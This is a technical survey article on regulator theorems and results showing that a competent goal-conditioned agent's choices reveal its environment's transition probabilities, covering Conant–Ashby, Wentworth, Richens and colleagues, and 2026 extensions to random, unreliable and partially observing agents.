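The factors are necessary but not sufficient, because the loop must also be stable. In a numerical example from Purdue University, the error has poles at 0.1028 ± 0.6655i, and because their real part is positive, the error grows without limit. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) explains that engineers can treat the two problems separately, first building in the signal generator and then stabilizing the loop.

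Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version that uses only sets and functions, so it does not depend on linear equations. He assumes that

- the system always settles into a pattern driven by the outside signal;
- the controller then tracks the signal perfectly;
- the controller receives input from outside only when there is an error; and
- the controller's state reveals which state the signal generator is in.

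While tracking is perfect, the controller receives no input, so its next state depends only on its present one. Its states still correspond one-to-one to the generator's, so the two must change in step, and the controller is therefore running a copy of the generator. Wonham also argues that the third assumption follows from the others if tracking stays perfect under a wide enough range of changes to the system.

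These assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of Wonham's proof, asked whether the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove. The author replied that this sounded about right, but that Wonham claims the assumptions hold naturally in working controllers. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls one assumption in its own version quite strong and notes that many control strategies violate it. It adds that the "model" is a correspondence a designer finds between two systems and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

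The principle also covers only the signal generator. The cruise control contains a generator of constants, but no map of the road or equations for the engine. The principle requires exact cancellation too, and *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls an exact copy of the outside signal an unrealistic requirement in practice. For example, an oscillator tuned to 50 hertz leaves some error if the disturbance is at 51 hertz. The same paper describes integral control, where the signal is a constant, as the theory's clearest success.

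### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a broader claim about regulators of any kind, including the brain. In their setup, a system is in some state s, a regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They count a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

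is as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as it can.

Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state s. If it always chose the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy of the outcomes would be lower. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, so it gains nothing by using more than one. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

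This is a weak sense of "model". Suppose the state is the water pressure in a pipe, the action is how far a valve is open, and the flow is the product of the two. A regulator that keeps the valve closed produces zero flow at every pressure, so the entropy of the flow is zero. Its action is a constant function of the pressure, so it counts as a model although it ignores the pressure. A regulator that keeps a useful flow constant has to open the valve less as the pressure rises. By the theorem's criterion, both regulators are equally good. Conant and Ashby also admit that regulators with unnecessary randomness can be optimal without being models, which contradicts the paper's title.

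John Wentworth pointed out another hidden limitation of the proof in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator chooses its action with full knowledge of s, so it never has to infer anything. Wentworth first considered a regulator that sees only some data x and maximizes expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then takes the same action for any two observations that give the same posterior over s. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same result for a regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes, without Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. It also stresses that these results describe behaviour, not internal structure. The regulator acts as if it computed the posterior, but it could be a fixed table of responses.

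Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which states the environment could be in, and that these beliefs update consistently as the agent receives sensor input. The theorem needs very few assumptions, but the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation and can be trivial. The researchers use this to explain why simple robots can perform tasks without any apparent model.

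### Wentworth's repair

In Wentworth's main theorem, the agent has to keep information because it observes the data before it chooses an action. It sees data x and stores a summary m. It then loses access to x and receives a second input y, which specifies the payoffs of the game it is playing. It must choose its action using only m and y.

Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to decide which of the two tests to run, and writes a note about the result. The part goes into storage until she learns the costs the next day. The posterior can be 0.2, 0.286, 0.8 or 1. If she knows that both costs will be 1, she needs only two notes, "ship" and "scrap". If the costs in the second row of the table are also possible, she needs three, because posteriors of 0.8 and 1 now sometimes require different actions. If all three rows are possible, 0.2 and 0.286 must also have different notes, so she needs four,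 one for each posterior.

The general condition is that for any two observations with different posteriors, the best actions differ in some game. Wentworth calls a set of games that meets this condition sufficiently rich. If two observations with different posteriors had the same summary, the agent would play at least one game suboptimally. An optimal agent's summary therefore determines the posterior. If the agent also stores as little information as possible, it doesn't distinguish between observations with the same posterior, so the summary contains only the posterior. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the optimal strategy is unique.

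Blackwell had already shown in 1951 that the list of posteriors (calculated with equal prior probabilities) is as useful as the full result of an experiment for every decision problem. Under Wentworth's condition, no less information is enough, and the condition doesn't require every possible decision problem. In the example, three games are enough because there are only four posteriors. If the posterior could take any value between 0 and 1, every pair of values would need a game with a threshold between them.

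*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that all these regulator theorems follow easily from the fact that a probability distribution is a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth agreed fully about the original theorem and partly about his own.

The repaired theorem does not show that the summary is readable. The inspector could label her notes with four colours, and only someone who knew the code could recover the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that can look at the data again after it learns the game, since that agent doesn't need a summary. Finally, it requires exactly optimal play. If the three cost pairs are equally likely and the inspector uses the same note for 0.2 and 0.286, her average cost rises only from 0.333 to 0.35.

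The theorem also applies to learned models. Let s be an environment's transition probabilities, x the agent's past experience, and y the goal it is given later. If the goals are varied enough, an optimal agent that can't revisit its experience must store everything that experience revealed about the transition probabilities. This may still be little, because the posterior is only as precise as the data allow. The theorem on goal-conditioned agents gives an observer a way to infer what the agent has stored from its behaviour.

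## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals

If an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can compute the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved this in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents of any design, including those that learned without a model. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, the result holds even for agents that often fail. The paper appears in the proceedings of the ICML machine-learning conference as *General agents need world models* (2025).

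Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a model and a policy. The theorem covers the remaining case, in which an observer finds the model from the goal and the policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour alone is not enough to find both the goal and the model, because many pairs fit the same behaviour. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. The theorem avoids this problem because the observer chooses the goals.

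### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a Markov decision process with goals instead of rewards and no discount factor. A basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, and when the agent's state and action must be in that set. The time can be "now" (the current step), "next" (one step later), or "eventually" (any later point, with no deadline).

Basic goals combine into sequences or either-or goals. In a sequence, the agent must meet several sub-goals in order, and the depth is the number of sub-goals. In an either-or goal, the agent can choose between several sequences, and the depth is that of the longest one. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, getting the right outcome at each of a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer may be the better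 choice.

The agent gets only one attempt at a "next" sub-goal. Suppose the goal is to eventually press a button and see a green light at the next step. If the light is red after the first press, the agent has failed, even if it presses again and gets green. Without this rule, the agent could press until the light turned green. It would always succeed, whether the probability of green was 90% or 1%, so we could learn nothing about that probability from its choices.

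The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best policy:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best policy. For example, if the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ = 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem requires only this level of competence, and the agent's preferences don't have to be consistent in any other way.

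The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the permanent states in Letcher and colleagues' counterexample. The agent is assumed to see the current state and not to choose its actions at random, but later work drops these two assumptions.

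### Offering the agent a choice

Suppose the observer wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A "try" consists of eventually being in s and taking action a. It succeeds if the next state is s′ and fails otherwise. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal with two options:

- take action a now, then make N tries, of which at most m succeed;
- take another action b now, then make N tries, of which more than m succeed.

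The first action commits the agent to one of the options, so the observer only needs to see that action. Each try takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one, so a goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1. The agent can meet each option through any one of a set of sequences, one for each order of successes and failures that fits the option. With 20 tries, the two options together contain about a million sequences.

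The proof calculates the best achievable chance for each option in three steps.

1. The agent can always return to s for another try. In every state it takes the action most likely to bring it one step closer to s, and if it ends up somewhere else, it continues from there. Since there is no deadline and it always has some chance of getting through, it reaches s with probability 1.
2. No policy can do better than this. Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that takes the agent straight back to s from anywhere. An extra action cannot lower the best achievable chance. With it, the chance of any particular order with r successes is p^r (1 − p)^(N − r). The policy in step 1 achieves the same chance without the extra action, so it is optimal.
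3. Two different orders cannot both occur, so their chances add up. The number of successes, X, therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.

The best chance of success is P(X ≤ m) for the first option and P(X > m) for the second. Both depend only on p, N and m, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect the choice.

### The switch at seven

Suppose p = 0.35 and N = 20. The observer asks the agent to choose at m = 0, then again at larger and larger values of m.

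| m | Chance of at most m successes | Chance of more than m successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than m |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than m |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most m |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most m |

An optimal agent switches at m = 7, the median of X. The observer divides 7 by the 20 tries and estimates p as 0.35. The agent would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.33 and 0.38, so the estimate is exactly right only by coincidence.

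An agent with δ = 0.2 can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. The ratio is 71% at m = 6 and 66% at m = 7, so the agent still has to switch at m = 7. With δ = 0.4, it may choose either option at m = 6 and m = 7. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.30 and 0.40. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses the same p and N to illustrate its proof for agents that choose at random.

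As m increases, a suboptimal agent may switch back and forth between the two options while their chances are similar. The proof uses the smallest m at which the agent chooses "at most m", but the argument works for any m at which the agent chooses "at most m" after choosing "more than m − 1" at m − 1. The observer can therefore find such an m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most five questions for N = 20.

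### The error bound

Let m* be the value at which the agent switches. Its choices at m* − 1 and m* imply two inequalities:

P(X ≤ m*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ m*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

For δ = 0 the right-hand sides are 1/2, and the inequalities define the median. For larger δ, m* can be further from the middle of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then gives

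|m* − Np| ≤ √( Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ) )

Dividing by N and using N = (n − 1)/2, where n is the depth of the goal, gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate p̂ = m*/N:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks with depth because the spread of X grows only like √N, while the estimate divides by N.

| True probability p | Failure rate δ | Bound at depth 50 | Bound at depth 500 |
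|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.293 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

The first two rows show that an agent can fail often and still reveal the probability, if it can handle long enough goals. *Math for AI safety* describes the bound as holding "even for agents that usually fail". An agent with δ = 0.9 needs goals of depth about 4,800 to match the bound of 0.030 in the first row. Lowering δ from 0.04 to 0 reduces the bound by only 2%.

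The bound is not tight. With 20 tries, p = 0.35 and δ = 0.4, it allows an error of 0.14, but the largest possible error in the example above is 0.05. For agents with a small failure rate and goals with many tries, Richens and colleagues derive a better approximation, using the estimate (m* − ½)/N:

error ≲ δ √( πp(1 − p)/(8N) ) + 3/N

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.04 and depth 500, this gives 0.013 instead of 0.030.

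If p is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 cannot choose an option that is certain to fail when the other one can succeed, so it never gets these transitions wrong. If the observer already knows that the environment is deterministic, a single try is therefore enough for each transition. (The pseudocode in the paper starts at m = 1 and subtracts the half, so it returns 1/(2N) instead of 0 for an impossible transition.)

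### Rare transitions

For p = 0.01, the bound at depth 50 is 0.020, twice the probability. A goal of that depth has room for 24 tries, and the chance that all of them fail is 79%. An optimal agent therefore chooses "at most 0" straight away, and the observer's estimate is 0. It takes 69 tries, and so a goal of depth 139, for the chance of no success to fall below one-half. For p = 0.001, it takes 693 tries. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or a nonzero failure rate may only need to learn the more common transitions.

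This limit applies to the goals in the proof, which compare the results of repeated tries at a single transition. A goal could also compare two transitions. Suppose the environment has another transition with probability 0.5, and the agent can choose between one success at the rare transition and several successes in a row at the common one. The chance of six in a row is 0.0156 and of seven is 0.0078, so a good agent prefers six in a row to the rare transition, but the rare transition to seven in a row. From these choices, an observer who knows the common probability can place p between 0.0078 and 0.0156, using goals of depth 15 or less. An agent that is competent on all goals of depth 50 may therefore have to know more about rare events than the bound suggests.

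### How many goals the agent must handle

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent on every goal of depth n or less, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The proof needs far fewer goals. For each transition, it uses one either-or goal per value of m, which is about as many goals as there are tries. An agent's choices can therefore reveal some transition probabilities accurately even if the agent is incompetent on goals that involve other transitions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) builds on this to give guarantees for individual transitions.

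The few goals the proof needs are unusual. Choosing between "at most seven successes in twenty" and "more than seven" is close to answering a direct question about p. A robot could cook and clean well without ever having to make such a choice, and then the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. This holds if "generalise" includes goals like these. They argue that many other sets of simple goals are probably sufficient too, and give one example, which they used in their experiment.

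### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is infinite at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues analysed agents with short-term goals separately. They call an agent myopic if its goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, such as "be in the shelter at the next step". They prove in their second theorem that an observer cannot put any limits on a transition probability using only the choices of an optimal myopic agent.

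Suppose there are two states, inside and outside a shelter. Action a leads into the shelter with probability 0.7 and action b with probability 0.6. An optimal agent chooses a if its goal is to be inside at the next step, and b if its goal is to be outside. It would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.07 and 0.06, or 0.97 and 0.96, because it only needs to know which action is better for each goal.

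The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same transition probabilities. Every action is then optimal for every myopic goal, so any choices are consistent with any such probabilities. The conclusion also holds in environments without ties between actions, because one can mix every action's transition probabilities with the same distribution. This shrinks the differences between actions but keeps their order for every goal, and it can give any single probability any value strictly between 0 and 1.

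Depth-1 goals without a deadline don't help recover the transition probabilities either. In the environments that the theorem covers, the agent can always reach any state eventually, so the best achievable chance of success is 1 whatever the probabilities are. For Letcher and colleagues, goals of reaching a single state were usually enough, because Q-values include a discount factor and so depend on how long the agent takes. Here the probabilities affect success only in sequences where a "next" sub-goal follows an "eventually" sub-goal.

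### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. The model-based agent took random actions for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and used these estimates to choose between goals. The extraction algorithm had access only to the choices. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience.

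They used simpler goals than those in the proof. The observer first asks the agent to choose between one success and one failure, which shows whether p is above or below one-half. If the agent prefers a failure, the observer offers N failures in a row or m successes in a row, and raises m until the agent prefers the failures. For p = 0.35 and N = 20, the chance of 20 failures is 0.00018. The chance of eight successes is 0.00023 and the chance of nine is 0.00008, so an optimal agent switches at nine. The observer then solves

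P^8.5 = (1 − P)^20

and gets P = 0.356. Each option is now a single sequence instead of thousands, but Richens and colleagues note that the error bounds are weaker.

Long runs of successes or failures magnify small errors in the agent's model. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.35 and the agent believes it is 0.38. The agent then prefers 49 successes in a row to 100 failures in a row, although the successes are over 4,000 times less likely. Its failure rate on this goal is more than 0.999. At every depth in the experiment, every group of agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing.

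The researchers therefore measured the failure rate averaged over all the goals in the extraction. For each amount of experience, they estimated the greatest depth at which this average stayed at 0.04 or less. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of their extracted models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, like the bound in the theorem. The table shows the average error for some of the agents.

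| Depth of the observer's goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For a fixed amount of experience, goals deeper than about 50 to 100 barely reduce the error further. The remaining error probably comes from the agent's own model. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, the agent tries each pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the error in the last row. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent does well by the standards of its own model rather than the true one, the same algorithm recovers the agent's model, with the same bound.

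The experiment shows that the extraction works even when the agent sometimes fails completely. This agent started with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that learns without a model acquires one. Letcher and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that question, because their agents learned only Q-values.

An agent's policy can encode the transition probabilities even if the agent never uses them to plan. A lookup table that listed the right first action for every goal would reveal them just as well.

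Researchers usually look for a world model in a neural network by training a second, smaller model to read it from the network's activations. Extracting the world model from the agent's choices requires no such training and works even when the internals are secret, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has. For example, an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its failure rate is too high for the theorem to apply, while reading its activations might still reveal the model.

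### Why longer goals demand more and higher orders demand less

Longer goals narrow the range of probabilities that fit the agent's choices. With one try, an optimal agent's choices show only whether p is above or below 0.5. With two tries, they show whether p is below 0.29, between 0.29 and 0.71, or above 0.71. With 20 tries, there are 21 possible ranges, none wider than about 0.05.

In value equivalence, by contrast, replacing the order k with a multiple of k can add models but never removes any. Grimm and colleagues also proved that if a model only has to be right about each policy's own value function, every order gives the same set of models.

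One reason for the difference is that the set of goals of depth n includes all shorter goals, so increasing n adds tests and keeps the old ones. Increasing k replaces the old test with a new one. If a model had to match the environment at every order from 1 to k, the set of value-equivalent models could not grow with k either. It would equal the set for order 1, provided that updating a function in the task set always gives another function in that set.

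The tests also differ in whether errors can cancel. In the earlier two-state swap environment, the "stay" model passed at order 2 because that test checks only the result of both updates. A sequence of goals can require a particular state after every action, so an error at one step cannot cancel an error at another. For example, the goal of taking the action in state 1 and being in state 2 at the next step is always achieved in the environment but is impossible under the "stay" model. This goal remains in the task set no matter how long the other goals become.

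Finally, the goals have no discount factor. The hundredth try counts as much as the first, so each additional try gives the observer more information about p. In value equivalence, by contrast, discounting removes almost all the effect that a model's errors in predicting where the agent ends up after many updates would have on the result.

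## Agents that are unreliable, random or only partly sighted

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the state of its environment, never chooses at random, and keeps the same failure rate on every goal up to depth n. Few agents in use meet these conditions. Many trained policies are random by design, robots see only what their sensors pick up, and ability varies from one task to another. In 2026 several researchers worked out how much of the result still holds without each assumption.

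### Agents that choose at random

In the 2025 proof, the agent's first action commits it to either "at most m successes in N tries" or "more than m". A random agent can take each first action with some probability. Santiago Cifuentes shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the observer can still estimate the transition probability p by finding the m at which the agent's more likely choice switches from one option to the other.

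The same limit on failure rate constrains a random agent less than a deterministic one. Suppose the better option has a 60% chance of success and the worse one 40%. A deterministic agent that picks the worse one succeeds two-thirds as often as the best policy, so its failure rate is 1/3. An agent that picks it half the time succeeds 50% of the time, so its failure rate is only 1/6. The failure rate halves in this way whatever the two chances are. A random agent with failure rate δ can therefore pick the worse option at least half the time exactly when a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ can pick it. Cifuentes doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his inequalities. With p = 0.35 and 20 tries, a deterministic agent with δ = 0.2 had to switch at m = 7, while a random one can switch at 6, 7 or 8.

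Cifuentes's theorem requires δ < 1/2 because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options fails at most half the time on these goals, yet its choices reveal nothing about p. The 2025 bound held for deterministic agents that fail 90% of the time, but it does not extend to random agents that fail that often. Cifuentes attributes the limit on δ to the proof's use of goals with two alternatives.

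For N tries, his bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.04 and 250 tries, this gives 0.041, against 0.030 for a deterministic agent under the 2025 bound. The difference is mostly due to the method of proof, since replacing δ by 2δ in the 2025 bound gives a valid limit for random agents that is still 0.030 here. His bound is better when δ is close to 1/2, because L grows slowly.

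### Long runs instead of counts

Cifuentes also proves a bound for the simpler goals from Richens and colleagues' experiment, which offer either r successes in a row or N failures in a row. This bound shrinks like (log N)/N, faster than the 1/√N of the 2025 theorem.

An optimal agent prefers the successes if p^r is larger than (1 − p)^N. Taking logarithms, this means that

r/N < log(1 − p) / log p

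The right-hand side increases with p, so each choice limits p from one side. In the earlier example with p = 0.35 and N = 20, the agent preferred eight successes to the failures but did not prefer nine. Only probabilities between 0.346 and 0.365 fit these two choices, a range of about 0.02. The questions about counts left a range of about 0.05 for the same number of tries. If the agent prefers N failures even to a single success, p is at most about (log N)/N, and the observer estimates it as 0.

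The theorem covers deterministic agents with δ < 1/2. It should also hold for random agents with δ < 1/4, by the doubling argument above.

The rate is faster because the demand on the agent is stricter. An agent that believes p is 0.38 when the true value is 0.35 can fail more than 99.9% of the time if it must choose between runs of up to 100 tries, as an earlier section showed. The same agent's worst failure rate on questions about counts over 100 tries is below 60%. An agent that keeps its failure rate below one-half on long runs must already know p very precisely.

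### Can any agent keep a uniform failure rate?

In *World Models in Pieces*, Yikai Lu and colleagues argue that no bound below 1 on an imperfect agent's failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 90% as often as the best policy. A longer goal can require it to repeat that goal several times, returning to its starting state in between. The agent succeeds less than half as often as the best policy after seven rounds, and less than a tenth as often after 22.

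Their proposition applies only to deterministic agents without memory, whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. There is a simpler argument for these agents. Such an agent always takes the same action in a given state while it pursues a goal, so it can never achieve "take action a in state s, then later take action b in state s". The best policy always achieves this goal, so the agent's failure rate is already 1 at depth 2.

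The proposition can fail for agents with memory, which the 2025 theorem allows. For example, an agent that is optimal on every goal except one, on which it falls 10% short, has a failure rate of 0.1 at every depth, because it need not repeat the mistake when that goal is part of a longer one. The proposition therefore does not show that the 2025 assumption is impossible to satisfy, but it does describe what happens to an agent that works through a long goal piece by piece, with errors that compound.

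### Certifying one transition at a time

Yikai Lu and colleagues conclude that an observer should test an agent on one transition at a time, and make claims only about the transitions on which it does well. In their test, the agent chooses between "exactly r successes in N tries" and "exactly r + 1", for each r from 0 to N − 1. An optimal agent prefers r if p, the transition's probability, is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its choices show which of N + 1 equal parts of the range from 0 to 1 contains p.

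If k is the smallest r at which the agent chooses "exactly r", the estimate is p̂ = (k + ½)/(N + 1). For δ < 1/2,

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/( 2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ) ) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.3 and N = 50, an optimal agent switches at r = 15, which gives an estimate of 0.304. An agent with δ = 0.04 can also switch at 14, which gives 0.284. The bound is 0.020.

The 2025 bound for n = 50 and the same p and δ is 0.094, but this is not directly comparable with the new bound, where 50 is the number of tries rather than the depth of the goal. A goal with 50 tries has depth 101, for which the 2025 bound is 0.066.

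| Tries | Goal depth | 2025 bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 501 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| 2,500 | 5,001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The new bound is better for short goals but stops improving, because its second term does not depend on N. With many tries, neighbouring counts have almost the same probability. With 10,000 tries and p = 0.3, "exactly 2,920" is 96% as likely as "exactly 2,921", so an agent with δ = 0.04 may choose "exactly 2,920", although an optimal agent would not switch to the lower count until near 3,000. The 2025 question compares "at most 2,920" with "more than 2,920". The second option is over 20 times as likely, so the agent has to choose it. Richens and colleagues' approximation for small failure rates is smaller than the new bound after about 290 tries.

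The algorithm that certifies a transition needs the true probability as an input. It issues a certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability and the chosen δ. Yikai Lu and colleagues suggest taking the probability from a simulator, recorded data or a targeted experiment. An auditor learns where the agent's choices fit the environment, but nothing new about the environment itself.

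In a test of the method, ten agents each took 4,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and planned with the estimates. The table shows the share of tested transitions that passed.

| Allowed failure rate δ | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
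| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Longer goals expose smaller errors, so fewer transitions pass the filter. The certified transitions had much smaller errors than the others, but this follows from the design, because the filter compares the agent's choices with the true value.

The results for a second environment, based on an Atari game, do not fit the theorem. For δ = 0.01, the mean error of the estimates rises from 0.028 with n = 10 to 0.053 with n = 100. The theorem allows an error of at most 0.008 for certified transitions with n = 100, so the reported figures can't be values of the quantity that the theorem bounds.

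In a 625-cell maze, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose a robot has to be outside at the next step. Door A opens 90% of the time and door B 30% of the time, and the robot tries door B. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude that door B opens at least as often as door A. The observer can't tell from this choice alone whether the robot has a wrong model of the doors or a correct model and a poor way of choosing.

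Another theorem in *World Models in Pieces* limits how close to the truth such a mistaken conclusion can be. Suppose an agent's failure rate is above η in the true environment, and a different model makes the same behaviour look good, with a failure rate of at most δ. For at least one state and action, that model must then shift more than

(η − δ) × (best achievable chance) / ((2 − δ)n)

of the probability to different next states, where n is the depth of the goals. For the robot, η is 2/3, δ is 0, the best achievable chance is 0.9 and n is 1, so the formula gives 0.3. This is exactly the smallest change that excuses the robot, since it makes both doors open 60% of the time. For longer goals the necessary change can be much smaller. If the agent fails half the time at depth 10, the best achievable chance is 0.8, and we allow a failure rate of 0.1, it is only 0.017.

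The theorem as stated is also wrong that an excusing model always exists. For example, an agent told to take action a now fails in every possible environment if it takes action b instead. The proof derives the size of the change but does not construct an excusing model. It also compares only the first n steps, so the formula does not cover goals without a deadline.

The theorem doesn't contradict the 2025 result, which recovers the agent's own model if the agent plans well with it. An observer who sees only poor performance doesn't know whether the agent does. Yikai Lu and colleagues therefore make no claims about transitions that fail their test.

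*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which even unlimited observation of an agent can't show whether its main problem is its model or the limited set of actions it considers. The agent can take one of three actions and earns 10 if it reaches a good state. Action 0 never leads there, action 1 does with probability q, and action 2 always does. The agent's model predicts that every action fails, and the agent compares only actions 0 and 1, choosing action 0 if they tie. It therefore always takes action 0 and earns nothing. If q is 0.8, correcting the model would raise its expected earnings to 8, so the model is the main problem. If q is 0.1, correcting the model would raise them only to 1, and the main problem is that the agent never considers action 2. In both cases the agent behaves the same way and has the same experiences, and its model is perfectly accurate about the one action it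 takes, so the cases can be told apart only by trying action 1.

### Competence on average

A worst-case failure rate is the same for an agent that fails on one goal as for one that fails on all of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with an average over all transitions and all values of m. Its theorem also allows random agents.

The proof treats each question about counts as a bet. If the better option has a chance of ½ + g and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its failure rate on this question is

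w × 4g/(1 + 2g)

A wrong bet barely lowers the agent's chance of success if the two options are nearly equally likely, but removes almost all of it if one option is nearly certain. If the average failure rate is low, the agent rarely bets wrongly on questions with a large g. Questions with a small g are rare, because they only occur when m is close to the expected number of successes. The observer estimates p by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than m" over all m, subtracting ½ and dividing by N.

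Let δ̄ be the average failure rate, and choose any g₀ between 0 and ½ to separate the near-ties from the other questions. Apart from terms of order 1/N, the average error over all transitions is at most

2 √( (1 + 2g₀)/(1 − 2g₀) ) × average of √( p(1 − p)/N ) + δ̄(1 + 2g₀)/(4g₀)

If p is around 0.3, N = 250 and δ̄ = 0.04, the best choice of g₀ gives a bound of about 0.16, five times the 2025 bound for a worst-case failure rate of 0.04. The second term is at least δ̄, so longer goals cannot bring the bound below the average failure rate. This is because an agent can have a low average failure rate and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

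This matters most in large environments, where almost all combinations of state, action and next state are impossible. Suppose an agent in the 68-square Four Rooms grid knows nothing and answers "at most m" to every question. It is right about every impossible transition, and for a transition with probability p, it is wrong on roughly a fraction p of the questions. The probabilities for each state and action sum to 1, so its average failure rate on long goals is about 1/68, or 0.015. The theorem still holds, since an estimate of 0 for every transition also has an average error of 1/68. But neither number is evidence that the agent knows anything about how to move around the grid. Averaging over only the possible transitions would be a much harder test.

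Average failure rates are easier to measure than worst-case ones. Richens and colleagues had to use an average in their experiment, although their theorem gives no guarantee for averages. Nayebi's theorem does give one, but for questions about counts, and the experiment used questions about runs.

### Agents that cannot see the state

In many environments the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, that doesn't fully determine the state. Cifuentes proves that his theorem for random agents still holds in this case, with the same bound, even if every state produces the same observation.

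An agent can meet the proof's goals without observing the state. It has to take action a in state s N times, with no deadline. Random actions will eventually achieve this with probability 1, because there is a route from every state to every other. Each try succeeds with probability p regardless of what the agent sees, so the best achievable chances are the same as for a fully sighted agent. The agent needs to know p only when it chooses its first action.

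An agent without memory may need to act at random when it can't tell some states apart. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, two of which look identical. To reach the third state, the agent has to take action a in one of these and action b in the other. A deterministic agent without memory takes the same action in both and never arrives, but an agent that acts at random arrives with probability 1.

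Cifuentes calls the theorem counterintuitive for agents that can't tell where they are, and explains it partly by the fact that the goals concern hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Suppose a delivery robot that can't look inside its parcels has to choose between "at most three of the next 20 parcels break" and "more than three break". To choose well, it has to know how often parcels break, and someone else has to check the result. If the goals concerned only what the robot can observe, it could do equally well without this knowledge. In the extreme case where all states look the same, the transition probabilities have no effect on any goal about observations, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know them and an observer can't recover them from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover in less extreme cases.

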